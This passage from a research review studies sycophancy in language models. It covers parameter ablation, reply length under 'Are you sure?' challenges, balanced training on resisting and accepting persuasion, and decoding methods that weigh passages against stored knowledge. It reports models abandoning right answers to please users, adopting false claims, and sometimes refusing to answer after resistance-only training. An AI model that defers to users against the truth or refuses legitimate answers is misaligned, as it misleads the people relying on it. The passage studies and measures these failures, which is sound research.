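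In the original test conditions, Llama gave way to users 57.4% of the time before the removal and 37.5% afterwards. Removing 1,000 random parameters of similar size from the same parts of the model had no effect. The targeted removal also reduced the influence of credible sources, although no such sources had appeared in the examples used to choose the parameters. The figures below give the increase in the log odds of an answer when someone endorsed it:

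| Claim added to the question | Llama, before → after removal | Qwen, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| False, from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| True, from the user | 5.91 → 2.95 | 19.06 → 13.29 |
| False, from a reliable source | 6.49 → 3.88 | 24.97 → 15.91 |
| True, from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

For Llama, the removal weakened the effect of a reliable source's true claims by 53% and of its false ones by 40%, so it damaged useful corrections more. For Qwen, the reductions were 25% and 36%. Although the two behaviours are linked, how much one falls relative to the other therefore differs between the models.

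General damage to the models is an unlikely explanation. Most scores on reading, knowledge and programming tests stayed close to their original levels, though Qwen's score on one broad knowledge test fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Both models still learned the meanings of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt about as well as before, so they hadn't stopped using their context.

The researchers also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The parameters chosen overlapped with those from the sycophancy selection by 39% for Llama and 30% for Qwen. Repeating the sycophancy selection with new examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, and selecting for trivia recall gave about 1%. The two behaviours seem to share part of their mechanism, but much of it may be separate.

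The trivia comparison does not rule out that some of the shared parameters help a model select an option that the prompt mentions. The user claims and source claims both referred to an option in a multiple-choice question, while the trivia questions had neither options nor claims. A control that mentioned an option without endorsing it would test this possibility.

The result also covers only factual questions. Removing the parameters didn't consistently reduce excessive praise of users' work or validation of their personal choices.

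### Short answers may exaggerate the trade-off

Shapira and colleagues' behavioural prompts asked only for the letter of an option. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that reply length matters a great deal when a user says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" He tested small Qwen3 and OLMo 2 models on multiple-choice questions and let them write a reply before giving their final answer.

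With at most 96 tokens for the reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With up to 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee gives a rule for when such a challenge helps:

break-even accuracy = correction rate ÷ (correction rate + abandonment rate)

A challenge raises a model's accuracy if that accuracy starts below the break-even level. With long replies, the break-even level was 43.2 ÷ (43.2 + 13.6), or 76%, and Qwen3-4B started at 66%, so the challenge helped. With short replies, the break-even level was 59%, and the challenge slightly lowered accuracy.

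Longer replies helped the model find its mistakes but didn't make it better at defending right answers. The user's challenge contained no evidence, so these figures measure how the model reconsiders an answer, not how it weighs a passage. Even so, they are a reason to repeat the tests of credible sources while giving the model room to reason.

Steering did worse than longer replies. When Lee took Qwen3-4B's answers without letting it reason, one steering setting reduced the share of right answers the model abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but also reduced its correction rate from 13.8% to 1.5%.

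### Training on both kinds of case

A training method can look successful if researchers test only whether the model resists false claims. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) trains a model to answer a question as it would if the user hadn't expressed a preference for a wrong option. The evaluation measured how often the model chose the user's suggestion and how accurately it answered questions without one. A model that ignored all suggestions, including true corrections, could do well on both measures. The tests of warnings about deceptive intent also didn't check whether the model still accepted true information, and the tests of training against repetition didn't show whether a model would still give weight to agreement between independent sources.

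When Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B only to resist pressure, the effect on how often it accepted corrections depended on the dataset. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely than the worse one. On a fact-checking dataset, the training made the model 32.9 points less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, but also 53.7 points less likely to correct a wrong one after reading an accurate note. On PopQA, the model became 41.9 points less likely to give way and 9.6 points more likely to accept a correction.

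Training on both behaviours together improved both in nine of 16 combinations of model and dataset. The trade-off is therefore common but not inevitable. However, every reference note in these tests supported the right answer, so a model that accepted every note would have scored perfectly on accepting true corrections.

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, included persuasion toward both right and wrong answers. They had Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B debate trivia questions, with one model arguing and the other responding. At each turn they generated several alternative replies, and each reply started its own branch of the conversation. A reply scored a point if its answer was right, plus a point for every right answer later in its branch.

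The researchers then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring of two alternatives. One version learned only from cases where it should resist, another only from cases where it should accept, and a third from equal numbers of both. The test also balanced the two. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a true correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
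| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accept only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training only for resistance almost eliminated the 70-billion-parameter model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't help the model keep right answers on this test, partly because some versions began refusing to answer. With balanced training, the model improved at both, while Mistral 7B kept more right answers (53.0%, up from 25.3%) but accepted fewer corrections (59.2%, down from 65.6%).

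Balanced training also helped in tests that measured only resistance. When a user asked "Are you sure?", the original 70-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1%, while the balanced version's stayed at about 73%. In the persuasive conversations that Xu and colleagues wrote, the model adopted 60.8% of the false claims before balanced training and 22.7% after it.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied when the balanced version of Llama 3.1 8B switched answers. They could predict its choice 95.9% of the time from the probabilities it gave its current answer and the proposed one. The training had apparently taught it to choose the more plausible answer. This works well for trivia that the model has partly learned, but poorly when the stored answer has a high probability but is out of date. For example, a model that gives a high probability to Argentina still being world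 champions would give a low probability to a correct report of Spain's win.

Later training methods also include both false and true claims. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) built one training set that rewards only resistance to false persuasion and another that also rewards accepting true persuasion. In its controlled training, *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* paired each wrong opinion from a user with a right one, so that the model wouldn't learn to disagree every time. Agreeing with a right opinion is easier than accepting a correction, though, because the model may already have known the answer.

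Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) study retrieved passages in *Parameters vs. Context*. They ask the model each question without a passage, then give it a passage and have it debate the answer with stronger models. They label each training example by whether the model's first answer, the passage or both were right. Training then makes right answers more likely and the wrong answers from the debate less likely, and the trained model answers without a debate.

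One category of training examples pairs a wrong stored answer with an accurate passage, so the model also practices accepting true corrections. In tests with both accurate and false passages, the researchers report that the model resisted false passages better and used accurate ones no less well. They left out questions that both the stored answer and the passage got wrong, so the method doesn't teach a model when to say that it doesn't know.

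### Changing how a model chooses its words

Jin and colleagues proposed two methods that act while the model is writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score and usually picks one with a high score. Their first method runs the model with and without the passages and combines the scores:

adjusted score = score with passages − α × score without passages

α sets how much of the score without the passage to subtract from the score with it. Suppose "Ransohoff" scores 6 without the passage and 5.5 with it, while "Preminger" scores 2 without it and 5 with it. The model would normally choose Ransohoff. With α at 0.5, Ransohoff gets 5.5 − 3 = 2.5 and Preminger gets 5 − 1 = 4, so the model switches to Preminger.

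This is the right result for *The Cardinal*, but the same arithmetic would favour a false passage over a correct stored answer. Jin and colleagues tested the first method only on questions that Llama 2 7B had answered wrongly. The average share of the true answer's words that appeared in the model's replies rose from 43.6% to 45.7% on Natural Questions and from 56.6% to 59.3% on TriviaQA. The test therefore measured acceptance of true corrections but not any loss of resistance to false passages.

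Their second method is meant to tell true passages from false ones. They trained one copy of the model to give true answers from a mixture of passages and another to give misleading answers, then subtracted a fraction of the second copy's scores from the first's. On Natural Questions with equal numbers of true and false passages, plus some irrelevant ones, the share of the true answer's words that the model produced rose from 42.6% to 72.4%. Training on such mixtures without the subtraction raised it to 69.8%, so most of the gain came from the training.

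Without passages, the original model scored only 44.9%, so the improved version probably accepted many true corrections, though the researchers didn't report those cases separately. The training may also have taught the model to recognise the style of ChatGPT, which wrote the false passages. That wouldn't help against a false passage written by a person.

*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) uses a newer method that can favour either the passage or the model's stored knowledge. It compares the model's predictions from each source and intervenes when they differ. The method starts with a strong preference for the passage if the user has asked for answers based strictly on the document, and leans towards stored knowledge if the user has asked for the truth and warned that the document may be wrong. In both cases it also takes into account how concentrated each set of predictions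 is and how consistent the stored answer is across three prompts.

Across five models, this raised factual accuracy by up to 65.4 percentage points on questions with misleading passages. The tests with accurate passages used three ordinary question sets, which weren't limited to questions the model would otherwise get wrong. The truth-seeking setting therefore still needs to be tested on questions where the model's stored answer is confident but outdated.
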